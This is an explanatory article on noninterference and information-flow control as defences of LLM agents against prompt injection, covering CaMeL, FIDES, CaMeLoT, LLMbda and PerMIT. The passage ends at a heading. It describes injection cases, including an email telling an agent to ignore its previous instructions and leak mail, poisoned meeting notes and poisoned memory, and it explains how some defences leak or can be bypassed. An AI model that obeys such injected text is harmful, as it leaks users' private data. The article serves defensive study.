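# Noninterference as a defence of LLM agents against prompt injection

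## What noninterference requires, and how it applies to prompt injection

Noninterference is a security property that a computer system has when the actions of one group of users have no effect on what another group can see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for shared systems, such as operating systems and databases. In these systems, someone with a low clearance must learn nothing about the work of someone with a high one. Designers of LLM agents have since adopted the property, often in a weakened form, to keep text written by strangers from steering what an agent does.

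An LLM agent is a program that carries out a user's task by having a large language model (LLM) choose which outside tools to call, such as tools that send email or make payments. The program passes the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the program makes it, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Tool results therefore end up in the same stream of text as the user's request.

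*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, the agent leaks private correspondence. In a prompt injection like this one, an attacker plants text in content that an agent reads, and the model obeys the text as if the user had written it.

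Filtering out such text does not work reliably. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to the models themselves. A database engine can separate commands from data, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text before it, and an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code outside the model that limit what the system can do. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) points out that testing against a benchmark of known attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds, and cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. A definition that covers every possible input is therefore attractive.

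### The definition

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) separates the system from the security policy. It models the system as a state machine with users, states, commands and outputs, and the policy as a set of statements about who must not affect whom. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if removing G's commands from any sequence of commands never changes the output that any user in G′ sees after the sequence. For example, if the commands for creating, writing and deleting a file do not interfere with a certain user, and the file did not exist at the start, the machine will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it.

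Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, put the definition into a notation that carries over easily to agents. A machine has states, actions and outputs. From state s, action a leads to the state step(s, a) and returns output(s, a). Each action belongs to a security domain, dom(a), which can be a user, a process or any other party. The policy is a relation u ⇝ v, read "u may interfere with v", and every domain may interfere with itself. For a sequence of actions α, purge(α, v) is what remains of α after deleting the actions of all domains that may not interfere with v. Finally, test(α, a) is the output of action a once the machine has run through α from its initial state. The machine is secure if, for every α and every a,

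test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a).

Rushby describes the action a as an experiment that a domain performs to learn about the past. If the domain cannot distinguish the full history from the purged one by any experiment, the forbidden actions have left no trace that it can find.

Nobody can check this equation directly, since α may have any length. Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, supplied the way round it, an "unwinding theorem" that replaces the condition on whole histories with conditions on single steps. In Rushby's version the person doing the proof first decides, for each domain u, which pairs of states look the same to u. Three conditions must then hold:

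1. Output consistency: if two states look the same to the domain that performs an action, the action returns the same output in both.
2. Step consistency: if two states look the same to u, they still look the same to u after any one action performed in both.
3. Local respect for the policy: an action by a domain that may not interfere with u leaves the state looking to u just as it did before.

The proof compares a run of the full sequence of actions with a run of the purged one, and shows that the two states always look the same to u. If the next action is in both sequences, step consistency keeps them looking the same. If purge removed the action, only the first machine changes state, and local respect means its new state looks the same to u as the old one. Output consistency then guarantees that the final outputs are equal. A designer therefore has to check each kind of action only once,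 instead of every possible history. Rushby also proves the converse, that any machine secure in this sense has some definition of "looks the same" that meets all three conditions.

### Deleting the attacker's email

In the inbox case, let the history α contain the user's request, the arrival of some emails from colleagues and the arrival of the attacker's email. Suppose the policy forbids the attacker to interfere with the agent's outgoing calls but, for simplicity, allows the colleagues to. Purge then deletes only the arrival of the attacker's email. An ordinary agent that obeys the injection sends a private email to the attacker when run on α, and a summary to the manager when run on the purged history. The outputs differ, so the agent is not secure.

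Which unwinding condition fails depends on what two states must share to "look the same". If they must share the contents of the mailbox, the arrival of the attacker's email breaks local respect. If the mailbox is left out but the conversation is included, step consistency fails, because the agent copies a hidden difference into the conversation when it reads the mailbox. If both are left out, output consistency fails, because the next tool call depends on the conversation.

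In a different design, a planner, the part of the agent that decides which tools to call, fixes the tool and the recipient from the user's request alone. A separate model with no tools reads the emails and writes the summary, which the planner never sees. Two states now look the same if they have the same request and plan. Neither the attacker's email nor the act of reading changes the request or the plan, and the tool and recipient come from the plan. All three conditions therefore hold, even if the second model follows every instruction in the emails.

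Noninterference holds only for the tool and the recipient. The body of the message still changes when the email is removed, even if the email is innocent, because a useful summary depends on what the emails say. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email can still instruct the summarising model to produce an empty summary. Their stricter alternative, which requires every argument of the call to be trusted, would block that attack, but it would also block any summary of a stranger's email.

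The protection therefore depends on which outputs the policy covers. In Rushby's terms, one domain observes the tool and the recipient, another observes the message body, and the outsider may interfere only with the second. Costa and colleagues describe a rule of this kind for sending messages, in which the choice of tool and the recipient must come from a trusted context but the body may depend on untrusted content. This rule does not protect the manager from a false claim in the summary that the project is on schedule.

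Noninterference was defined in 1982 for deterministic machines. A language model samples its replies, so two runs on the same input can differ by chance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) therefore prove a probabilistic version of the property in *The LLMbda Calculus*.

### Secrets and untrusted text

Noninterference was originally used to protect confidentiality. Secrets are the "high" inputs, and they must not affect the "low" outputs that an attacker can observe. In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) describe the usual proof, which shows that an attacker sees no difference between two executions that differ only in their confidential input. They credit Kenneth Biba with observing that integrity is the mirror image of confidentiality. Integrity keeps information from flowing in from the wrong sources, rather than out to the wrong destinations.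 For integrity, untrusted text is the "high" input, and the actions that must stay trustworthy are the "low" outputs.

Confidentiality requires that changing the private emails, while the attacker's email stays the same, does not change what reaches the attacker's address. Integrity requires that changing the attacker's email, while the private emails stay the same, does not change which tool the agent calls or for whom. The injection in the inbox case violates both. An injection that made the agent delete a calendar entry could violate only integrity, and an agent that pasted a private email into a public web search, with no attacker involved, would violate only confidentiality.

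Integrity is not an exact counterpart of confidentiality. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity without any outside influence, just by computing something wrongly. An agent that misreads the request and writes to the same wrong manager with or without the attacker's email still passes the noninterference test.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control is the usual way to enforce such policies. It attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels through every computation and checks them before an action. The underlying mathematics goes back to Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, published in 1976. A label for an agent's data has an integrity half, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality half, public or secret, which makes four combinations:

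| Label | Example | May flow into data labelled |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | the user's request | any of the four |
| untrusted, public | a web page | untrusted, public; untrusted, secret |
| trusted, secret | a record from a company database | trusted, secret; untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, secret | a summary of that record and that web page | untrusted, secret |

The two middle labels, "untrusted, public" and "trusted, secret", are not comparable, so data may not flow from either one to the other. The join of two labels is the lowest label that both may flow into. A result is therefore untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and secret if any of them is secret, so joining the two middle labels gives "untrusted, secret". The same rule applies to finer labels, such as those of Costa and colleagues, which can list who may read a document. The join is then the intersection of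 the lists, so a text built from one document open to A, B and C and another open to B, C and D is open to B and C only.

Since a join never lowers a label, labels tend to rise as a program runs. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep and say it makes run-time labelling too restrictive for general use. The problem is severe for agents, because once one untrusted email enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards is computed partly from untrusted text.

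### Leaks through the path a program takes

Labelling copied data is the easy part of enforcing noninterference. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) distinguishes explicit flows, in which a program copies a value or computes with it, from implicit flows, in which the value determines what the program does. In the paper's example, a program sets y to 1 and then, if x is 0, sets y to 0. If x can only be 0 or 1, y always ends up equal to x, though the program never copies x into y.

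Garby and colleagues give an agent example in which a program emails the word "rich!" to an attacker if the account balance exceeds a threshold. The message contains no part of the balance, but the attacker can learn something about the balance from whether the message arrives. Prompt injection uses both explicit and implicit flows. The movement of the attacker's address from the email into the recipient field is an explicit flow, while the agent's decision to send a second message at all is an implicit one.

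A monitor can catch the simple version by treating everything inside the "if" as secret. Garby and colleagues adapt an old example that defeats a monitor which raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to that variable. Two flags start out true and public. If the balance is high, the program sets the first flag to false. If the first flag is still true, it sets the second to false. It then sends the email if the second flag is true. With a high balance, the monitor marks the first flag as secret, but the program skips the assignment to the second, which stays public, and the email goes out. With a low balance, nothing becomes secret and no email goes out. The monitor allows both runs, but whether the email goes out reveals whether the balance is high.

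The example shows why a single run is not enough to tell whether a system satisfies noninterference, and Clarkson and Schneider (2009) generalise the point in *Hyperproperties*. A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" is a property of individual runs, so one log is enough to find a violation. Noninterference is a property of the whole set of runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another, with the high inputs removed. A log showing that the agent sent a summary to the manager could come from a secure agent or from one that would have obeyed a better-worded injection. A monitor that watches one run at a time must therefore enforce either a stricter property than noninterference, which means refusing some harmless runs, or a weaker one.

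### Permitted exceptions

Useful systems nearly always need to allow some otherwise forbidden flow under controlled conditions. In Rushby's example, information may move freely up the scale from unclassified to top secret, but may come down only through a downgrader, a domain that releases documents. The relation ⇝ is then intransitive, because top secret may interfere with the downgrader, and the downgrader with confidential, but top secret may not interfere with confidential directly. The ordinary purge is too strict for this policy. It deletes all top-secret actions, including those that wrote a document the downgrader later released, so a machine that works as intended fails the test.

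Rushby adopts a repair by Haigh and Young. The new function, ipurge, keeps an action if later actions form a permitted chain from its domain to the observer, and deletes it otherwise. Only one of the three unwinding conditions changes. Step consistency now applies only when the two states also look the same to the acting domain. For an agent, the intermediary in such a chain could be a user who approves a recipient whose address came from an email. The email may affect the agent's calls only after the approval.

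Deliberately relabelling secret data as public is called declassification, and deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. The intransitive definition guarantees that the flow passes through the intermediary, but what the intermediary must do is a separate problem, as Rushby says of a similar design. A downgrader that released every document it received would satisfy the definition. A single approval can also let through more than the approver intended, because ipurge keeps all the earlier actions that could have reached the intermediary.

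Dongol considers an assistant that answers any emailed meeting request with the user's free times, no matter who sent it. The user wants this disclosure, but plain noninterference forbids it. To permit it through declassification, someone has to write a release policy for each task.

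## How CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Label creep is hard to avoid in an LLM agent because nobody can tell which parts of a conversation shaped the model's reply. The only safe label for the reply is the join of the labels on all the messages before it. Costa and colleagues describe a simple agent that follows this rule by keeping one label for the whole conversation, raising it when a message with a higher label arrives, and putting it on every reply. If the reply requests a tool call, the choice of tool and all the arguments get the same label.

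If a user asks this agent to read three emails and forward them to a colleague, the call to read the mailbox is trusted, but the call to forward the emails is not, even though the user named the colleague. A policy check that blocks untrusted calls will stop the forwarding, as well as every later call it covers in that run.

One option is to label replies less cautiously. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a subset of the messages that yields a similar reply, regenerates the reply from that subset and labels it accordingly. CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, and FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, instead keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools.

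### The dual-LLM pattern

Both systems build on Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides an assistant between two language models and a controller made of ordinary code. The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools, stores their results in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

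If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches the email and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2 and reports to the privileged model that the summary is ready. The privileged model then requests that the controller display $VAR2. The privileged model's conversation stays trusted because neither the email's text nor the summary's text enters it.

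Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the quarantined model is sorting text into fixed categories and the controller has checked that the answer is one of them. He still called the solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants more complicated to build and worse to use, and because a single bug that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

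### CaMeL: a program written in advance

The dual-LLM pattern protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to them. In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans correctly, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But someone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document there. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts this as a flaw in the original pattern.

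CaMeL's privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well. A custom interpreter then runs the program step by step, making its calls to tools and to the quarantined model. Because the interpreter carries out every operation, it can record which values each new value came from.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tags that every value has. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. Parts of the same record can have different tags. A calendar event's description, for instance, is trusted only if the user wrote it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The policy for changing a password,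 for example, allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a plan of three steps:

1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a fourth step, replace the message or make the program call another tool, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything read the channel. The attacker can still substitute their own address, since it has the email format that the program requires the quarantined model to return. But that address came from the channel, so it is tagged as untrusted, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the program at step 3.

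The same policy stops the program even when nobody has attacked it, because Bob's real address also comes from the channel. Willison suggests that the system could send without asking if the user's policies already accept the address, and otherwise ask the user to approve it. For a confidential document, a policy can also check the "Readers" tag. If Bob may read the document and the attacker may not, the policy can tell their addresses apart without trusting the channel.

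Splitting the work between two models also helps protect privacy. The company that runs the privileged model sees the user's request but not the emails or files, and the quarantined model can be a smaller one that runs on the user's own machine.

### FIDES: hiding only what would raise the label

In FIDES, the planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, instead of following a program written in advance. A surrounding loop checks each call against a policy before making it. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a blocked call produced a message about the violation, so the planner could try something else. The loop also labels whatever a tool returns or stores with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool may have read. Untrusted text therefore remains untrusted when an agent saves it and later reads it back.

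When a tool result arrives, FIDES compares its label with the label of the conversation. If adding the result would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise the planner sees the result itself, whereas Willison's controller hides every result. FIDES makes this comparison for each part of a structured result, so the planner may see an email's date but only a variable name in place of the body.

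In one of the test tasks, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. FIDES hides the channel names and messages from the planner because they are untrusted, but the planner can still complete the task. It requests each channel's messages, gets back lists of variable names, finds that one list is empty, and adds Alice to that channel by its variable name. Anyone who can post in a channel can change its message count, but they can't use the count to give the planner instructions.

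Just before a tool call, FIDES replaces the variable names in the arguments with their contents, and each argument keeps its own label. A single call can therefore combine a trusted tool and recipient with an untrusted message body. The planner can also inspect a variable, which puts the contents into the conversation and raises the conversation's label. Hiding other data with the same label would then serve no purpose, so FIDES lets the planner read it directly.

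Costa and colleagues define two basic policies:

- Consequential actions: a call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- Confidentiality: data may go out through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

The confidentiality policy limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it, since an injected call can still send data to people who are allowed to have it. If a tool has only the consequential-actions policy, the agent may send secrets to outsiders, but only when no untrusted text has influenced the call. Costa and colleagues presume that the user intended such a call. A tool with both policies has the strongest protection.

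The rules in their tests are looser. The test for consequential actions looks only at the label on the decision to call the tool and ignores the arguments. The confidentiality test also rejects any outgoing message with an untrusted link, because a link can carry data to an attacker's server. Costa and colleagues combine the two tests in three ways:

| A call goes ahead if | Examples of tools |
|---|---|
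| it passes either test | sending an email or chat message, creating a calendar event |
| the decision to call the tool is trusted | making a payment, booking a hotel, deleting a file, changing a password |
| it passes both tests | adding participants to a calendar event |

Taken literally, these rules would not stop the attack on Bob's address. The planner's decision to send the document is trusted because the user asked for it, and the rule for email does not check whether the address came from a trusted source. A payment to an account number from a tampered invoice would pass for the same reason. The weakness is in the rules rather than the architecture, since FIDES has each argument's label when it checks a call. Costa and colleagues themselves suggest requiring a trusted recipient for messages.

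### Answers with a fixed type

Sometimes the planner needs information from hidden data to continue. FIDES lets it ask a quarantined model a question and specify the type of the answer, such as true or false, one item from a list, or free text. The software that runs the quarantined model enforces the type by constrained decoding, which rules out any token that would break the required format. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable.

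Costa and colleagues then add the type to the label, making each label a pair, such as "untrusted and public, true or false". They order types by how much information they can carry, with true-or-false values at the bottom, lists of options above them and free text at the top. The join of two labels takes the higher type and the higher security label. A policy can then allow an action based on an untrusted true-or-false answer but refuse one based on untrusted free text. This is a form of endorsement, and it generalises Willison's exception for fixed categories.

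Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that a policy that admits small values is hard to audit, because an observer of a run cannot tell whether an admitted value was a harmless answer or a real leak. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested did not use constrained decoding, because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it.

### Forwarding, summarising and scheduling

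Costa and colleagues use three example tasks to show what each mechanism adds. In these examples, they apply a simple rule that allows a tool call if the model generated it from trusted inputs.

In the simplest task, the user asks the agent to send the top three emails to someone as a Slack message. The basic agent from the start of this section fails because it writes the message after reading the emails. With variables, the planner reads the mailbox, receives a variable name and passes that name as the message body. The rule permits this because only the body is untrusted.

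If the user wants a summary instead, variables alone are not enough, because reading the emails to summarise them would make the planner's next call untrusted. The planner therefore asks the quarantined model for the summary, receives it in another variable, and sends it.

In both tasks the same sequence of calls works whatever the emails say. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. A task is data dependent if different contents require different calls, as when the user asks the agent to check the top three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES handles it in five steps:

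1. The planner reads the emails into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, with true or false as the only possible answers.
3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is true, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable.

The simple rule forbids the last step because the conversation has contained an untrusted value since step 3. Costa and colleagues propose a weaker policy that allows it, because they consider a single true-or-false value unlikely to carry an injection. The sender of an email can still decide whether the event exists and choose its date, time and participants, since these also come from the email. The sender cannot turn the calendar entry into a payment. If the planner offered a list of options, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an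 out-of-office reply or forwarding the email, the sender could steer it to any of them.

### Planning in advance and planning step by step

A CaMeL program could handle the meeting request with an ordinary "if" statement. The interpreter would test the quarantined model's answer, and the privileged model would never see it. This protects the privileged model, but the email still determines whether the program creates an event. CaMeL can track that influence. Garby and colleagues report that, in the account balance example, CaMeL blocks the outgoing email because the call to send it sits inside a branch that depends on the secret. As in FIDES, someone still has to decide whether an untrusted condition may trigger an action.

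The two designs differ more when the user cannot say in advance what the agent must do. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. A FIDES planner can inspect the list and then make whatever calls the policies still allow, whereas CaMeL's privileged model must write a program containing every possible call before it knows what is on the list.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on a task from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks paired with planted injections, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote the whole program from the user's request alone. The program looped through the instructions, with a branch for each tool, so the file's untrusted text determined which tools the program called. With policy checks switched off, an injection in the file succeeded. A plan written in advance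 therefore needs policy checks too.

A drawback of step-by-step planning in FIDES is that it asks the quarantined model one question at a time, and each question adds a turn. But FIDES runs the same loop for every task, which makes it easier to reason about formally than CaMeL, where the control structure is whatever code the model writes.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Software can also check a written plan before any tool runs. CaMeL itself checks its policies only when the program reaches each call, so a plan that breaks a rule at the last step fails after the earlier steps have run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a finite-state machine. Each state is a point in the program, labelled with the tools the program calls there and the origin of their arguments. A model checker, which examines every path through the machine, then tests it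 against rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

For the plan with Bob's address, the machine has five states: the start, the three steps and the end. The rule is that every direct message must go to a trusted recipient. The checker finds a path on which the recipient came from the quarantined model, so CaMeLoT describes this path to the privileged model and prompts it for a new plan. This repeats until a plan passes or CaMeLoT reaches the repair limit. Since no tool has run, this feedback cannot contain text from the channel.

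The method also covers rules about a whole run, which a check on a single call does not naturally express. Nikolaou and colleagues give examples from a security operations centre, where staff respond to cyberattacks: an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer, and must resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. They wrote seven such rules and an unsafe plan to break each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond CaMeL's, so the result mainly confirms that the two systems differ in which rules they can express.

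Checking a plan in advance cannot replace checks at run time. CaMeLoT fully reproduces 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depend on facts known only once the program runs, and CaMeLoT leaves almost all checks on who may read a value to CaMeL. CaMeLoT also treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted and considers every possible number of passes through a loop, so it can reject safe plans.

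### Use in products

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a software library for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature from version 1.3.0 (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Once a developer turns it on, FIDES by default hides untrusted results from the planner and sends questions about them to a quarantined model. The developer can instead let the planner read untrusted text and rely on the policy checks. In Microsoft's example, a bug report on a public GitHub page contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but because the file is private, the framework blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it.

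Two of the limitations Microsoft lists affect security and usefulness. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the framework treats them as trusted and public. Once untrusted text has entered the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text, so the original difficulty remains.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second experiment, in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch the experiment on, and it covers only some of the tools that GitHub offers to agents. GitHub's server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. Text that a colleague copies from a website into a private repository therefore counts as trusted.

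Google's Chrome agent has a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that Google says is "inspired partially" by the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and can veto it. The main planning model still reads web pages to decide what to do next, and Google acknowledges that this exposes it to prompt injection. The critic is also a language model, so its vetoes depend on model output rather than a fixed rule in ordinary code.

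## Which guarantees have been proved, and how they differ from noninterference

CaMeL has no soundness theorem, which would prove that its labels catch every flow they are meant to catch. Garby and colleagues report that its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Costa and colleagues claim a guarantee for FIDES that covers the copying of data but not the agent's choices. Garby and colleagues prove a property close to full noninterference for their own programming language. Dongol argues that noninterference is too strong a requirement for a useful agent.

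### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. It therefore misses information leaked when the program skips an assignment, as in the example of the two flags. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

The usual remedy is to stop a program as soon as code inside a branch that depends on a secret tries to change something public. A run that skips the branch continues, so an observer can learn one bit from whether the program stopped. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of this size. But CaMeL runs its interpreter inside a retry loop written in ordinary Python, which the interpreter's labels do not cover. Each attempt starts with clean labels, so someone who adapts each attempt to the result of the last can extract a whole secret bit by bit.

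Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a string template. Developers can fix such faults one at a time, but without a theorem they cannot tell whether any remain.

### Explicit secrecy in FIDES

Costa and colleagues state that the labelled loop in FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that other researchers had defined for software that tracks copied data. In their model, the tools share a datastore in which every variable is either public or secret, and the attacker sees every change to a public variable. Two datastores are low-equivalent if all their public variables agree. The tool calls in a run together amount to a function g, which turns the datastore at the start into the datastore at the end. An agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run from a datastore d₁ and every d₂ that is low-equivalent to d₁,

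g(d₁) is low-equivalent to g(d₂).

The function g comes from the run on d₁. The definition applies the same calls to d₂, even if the agent would have made different calls there. Noninterference would require running the agent again from d₂.

The bank agent that emails "rich!" only when the balance is high shows the difference. When the balance is high, g puts "rich!" in the outbox. The same g would also put it there if the balance were low, so the agent passes, even though it would not have sent the email in that case. An agent fails if it calls a tool that copies the balance into a public file, because g then produces a different file for each balance.

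FIDES is stricter than this definition in one respect. Once the planner has read the balance, everything it writes carries a secret label, so the confidentiality policy would block an email in which it typed "rich!". But the balance can still affect which call the planner makes. If two public web pages are stored in variables, the planner can forward one or the other depending on the balance, because the policy checks the label on the page but not the label on the decision to send it.

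Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as too restrictive. They argue that it would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool that may write public data after a call that may have read secret data. After opening one private email, an agent could not post anything in a public channel for the rest of the run, even on an unrelated subject. They prefer a compromise already used by web browsers and by TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages, and it assumes that the language model is deterministic.

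Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because a program can then leak information efficiently through its control flow. LLM agents fit this description well, since the text they read affects what they do next.

Later papers credit FIDES with more than explicit secrecy. Garby and colleagues write that it has a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop with any set of tools, though they too describe its confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) credits it with "integrity noninterference". The May 2025 version of the FIDES paper claims explicit secrecy and rejects noninterference, so the stronger descriptions may refer to a later revision and only to integrity.

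By 2024, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao had proved a form of noninterference for f-secure, an agent architecture in which an isolated planner writes structured plans from trusted data and untrusted components carry them out and refine them. According to Costa and colleagues, the working system still lets untrusted data affect the plans through implicit flows. The proof covered a model of the system that the implementation did not match.

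### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues build the labels into a programming language, so their proof is not tied to one architecture. The LLMbda calculus is a small functional language with operations for sending a prompt, receiving a reply, and forking or clearing a conversation. A program can also run a model's reply as code. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels on everything sent to it. A programmer can write a quarantined model in a few lines that fork the conversation, clear the copy, send it the untrusted text and return the reply, which keeps the untrusted label.

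The interpreter stops any program that tries to add a message to a public conversation from inside a secret branch, which closes the gap left by skipped assignments. Retry loops are ordinary LLMbda programs, so labels carry over from one attempt to the next. Generated code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, and nothing it computes can have a lower label. The proof therefore assumes nothing about the code an attacker might get the model to write.

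Because a model's replies are partly random, Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of the results that an observer can see. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs loop forever or stop at a failed check. Suppose an agent with access to a bank balance gives a stranger one of two answers, with the following probabilities:

| Result | Low balance | High balance | Larger of the two |
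|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "no" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| none | 0.1 | 0.3 | not counted |

Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI, requires the two distributions to have a common upper bound. This is a third distribution that gives each result at least as much probability as either of them does and totals at most 1. The smallest candidate takes the larger of the two probabilities for each result. In the example its total is exactly 1, so the agent passes. If the probability of "no" with the high balance were 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and the agent would fail.

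This definition requires that the unfinished runs could have finished in a way that made the two distributions equal. A secret may therefore affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else. Garby and colleagues first defined the guarantee by comparing only the finished runs, but found that definition incorrect. The example suggests why, since the probability of "yes" among finished runs is 2/3 with a low balance and 3/7 with a high one, even though the unfinished runs can account for the whole difference.

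TIPNI also limits how much an observer can learn. Garby and colleagues measure the leak by the statistical distance between the two distributions of results, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all results. They prove that the leak is at most the average of the two distributions' probabilities of not finishing. For any one result, the two probabilities differ by no more than the sum of their shortfalls from the common upper bound. Added up over all results, these shortfalls cannot exceed the combined probability of not finishing, and half of that is the average. With probabilities of not finishing of 0.1 and 0.3, the leak is at most 0.2, and the example reaches this limit. If the agent always finishes, the two distributions must be identical. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that often fails its checks.

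The main theorem is that every program in the calculus satisfies TIPNI for every observer, including programs that generate and run code. The proof uses a second, imaginary interpreter that replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer. This interpreter finishes at least as often as the real one, so it gives every visible result at least as much probability. It also never uses hidden data, so it produces the same distribution whatever that data is, and this distribution is the common upper bound that TIPNI requires.

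Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, and the theorems describe the same program that calls the language model. Another theorem shows that the program's results have the probabilities given by the calculus, provided the model's replies follow a fixed distribution for each conversation.

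The theorem's protection depends on the developer labelling every source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. If the developer marks incoming email as trusted, the theorem still holds, but it gives no protection against a malicious email. The formal model also treats all data sources as part of the program, so it does not describe a mail server or website that changes independently.

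### Endorsement and approval

LLMbda has an explicit endorsement operation, so a reviewer can see where a program relabels untrusted data as trusted. In an example by Garby and colleagues, an agent wants to use the category of an incoming email as the subject of its reply, but the email tool accepts only trusted subjects. A quarantined model picks the category, the program maps it to one of a few known tags, and the agent endorses the tag. The sender can influence which tag appears but cannot add any text. With n tags, the sender controls at most log₂ n bits, or two bits for four tags.

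Endorsement changes only the integrity half of a label. Garby and colleagues' second theorem shows that TIPNI still holds for an observer who looks only at confidentiality. Endorsement therefore cannot turn a secret into public data, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. It can still let an attacker's data reach a sensitive tool. For example, if a program endorses an account number from a tampered invoice, the payment tool will accept it. The basic calculus lets a planner endorse everything, although the developer can limit which values a program may endorse.

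Jiang and colleagues apply endorsement to an agent's memory, where planted text can lie dormant and take effect in a later session. PerMIT gives the main model only opaque references to untrusted memories. To use the content, the agent must first put the exact text through a confirmation gate, where a user or a verifying model accepts or refuses it. Jiang and colleagues prove two properties:

- Action Integrity: every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that the user approved, character for character, for that tool.
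- Reasoning Integrity: if two runs have the same user inputs, the same random choices and the same record of what the gate displayed and decided, the agent behaves identically in both, however much the hidden memories differ.

Reasoning Integrity is noninterference with an exception for whatever passes through the gate. The proofs assume that the system labels memories by source, never alters stored entries and displays them faithfully. Lean checks cover the single-user core, but not the part of PerMIT in which users share memories and approvals.

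An approval applies to a value and a tool, whatever the purpose, time or other arguments of the call. A user who approves a plumber's account number for one payment has also approved it for later payments of any size. The theorems hold whether or not the approved text is true, and a user who approves a false memory lets it influence the agent.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

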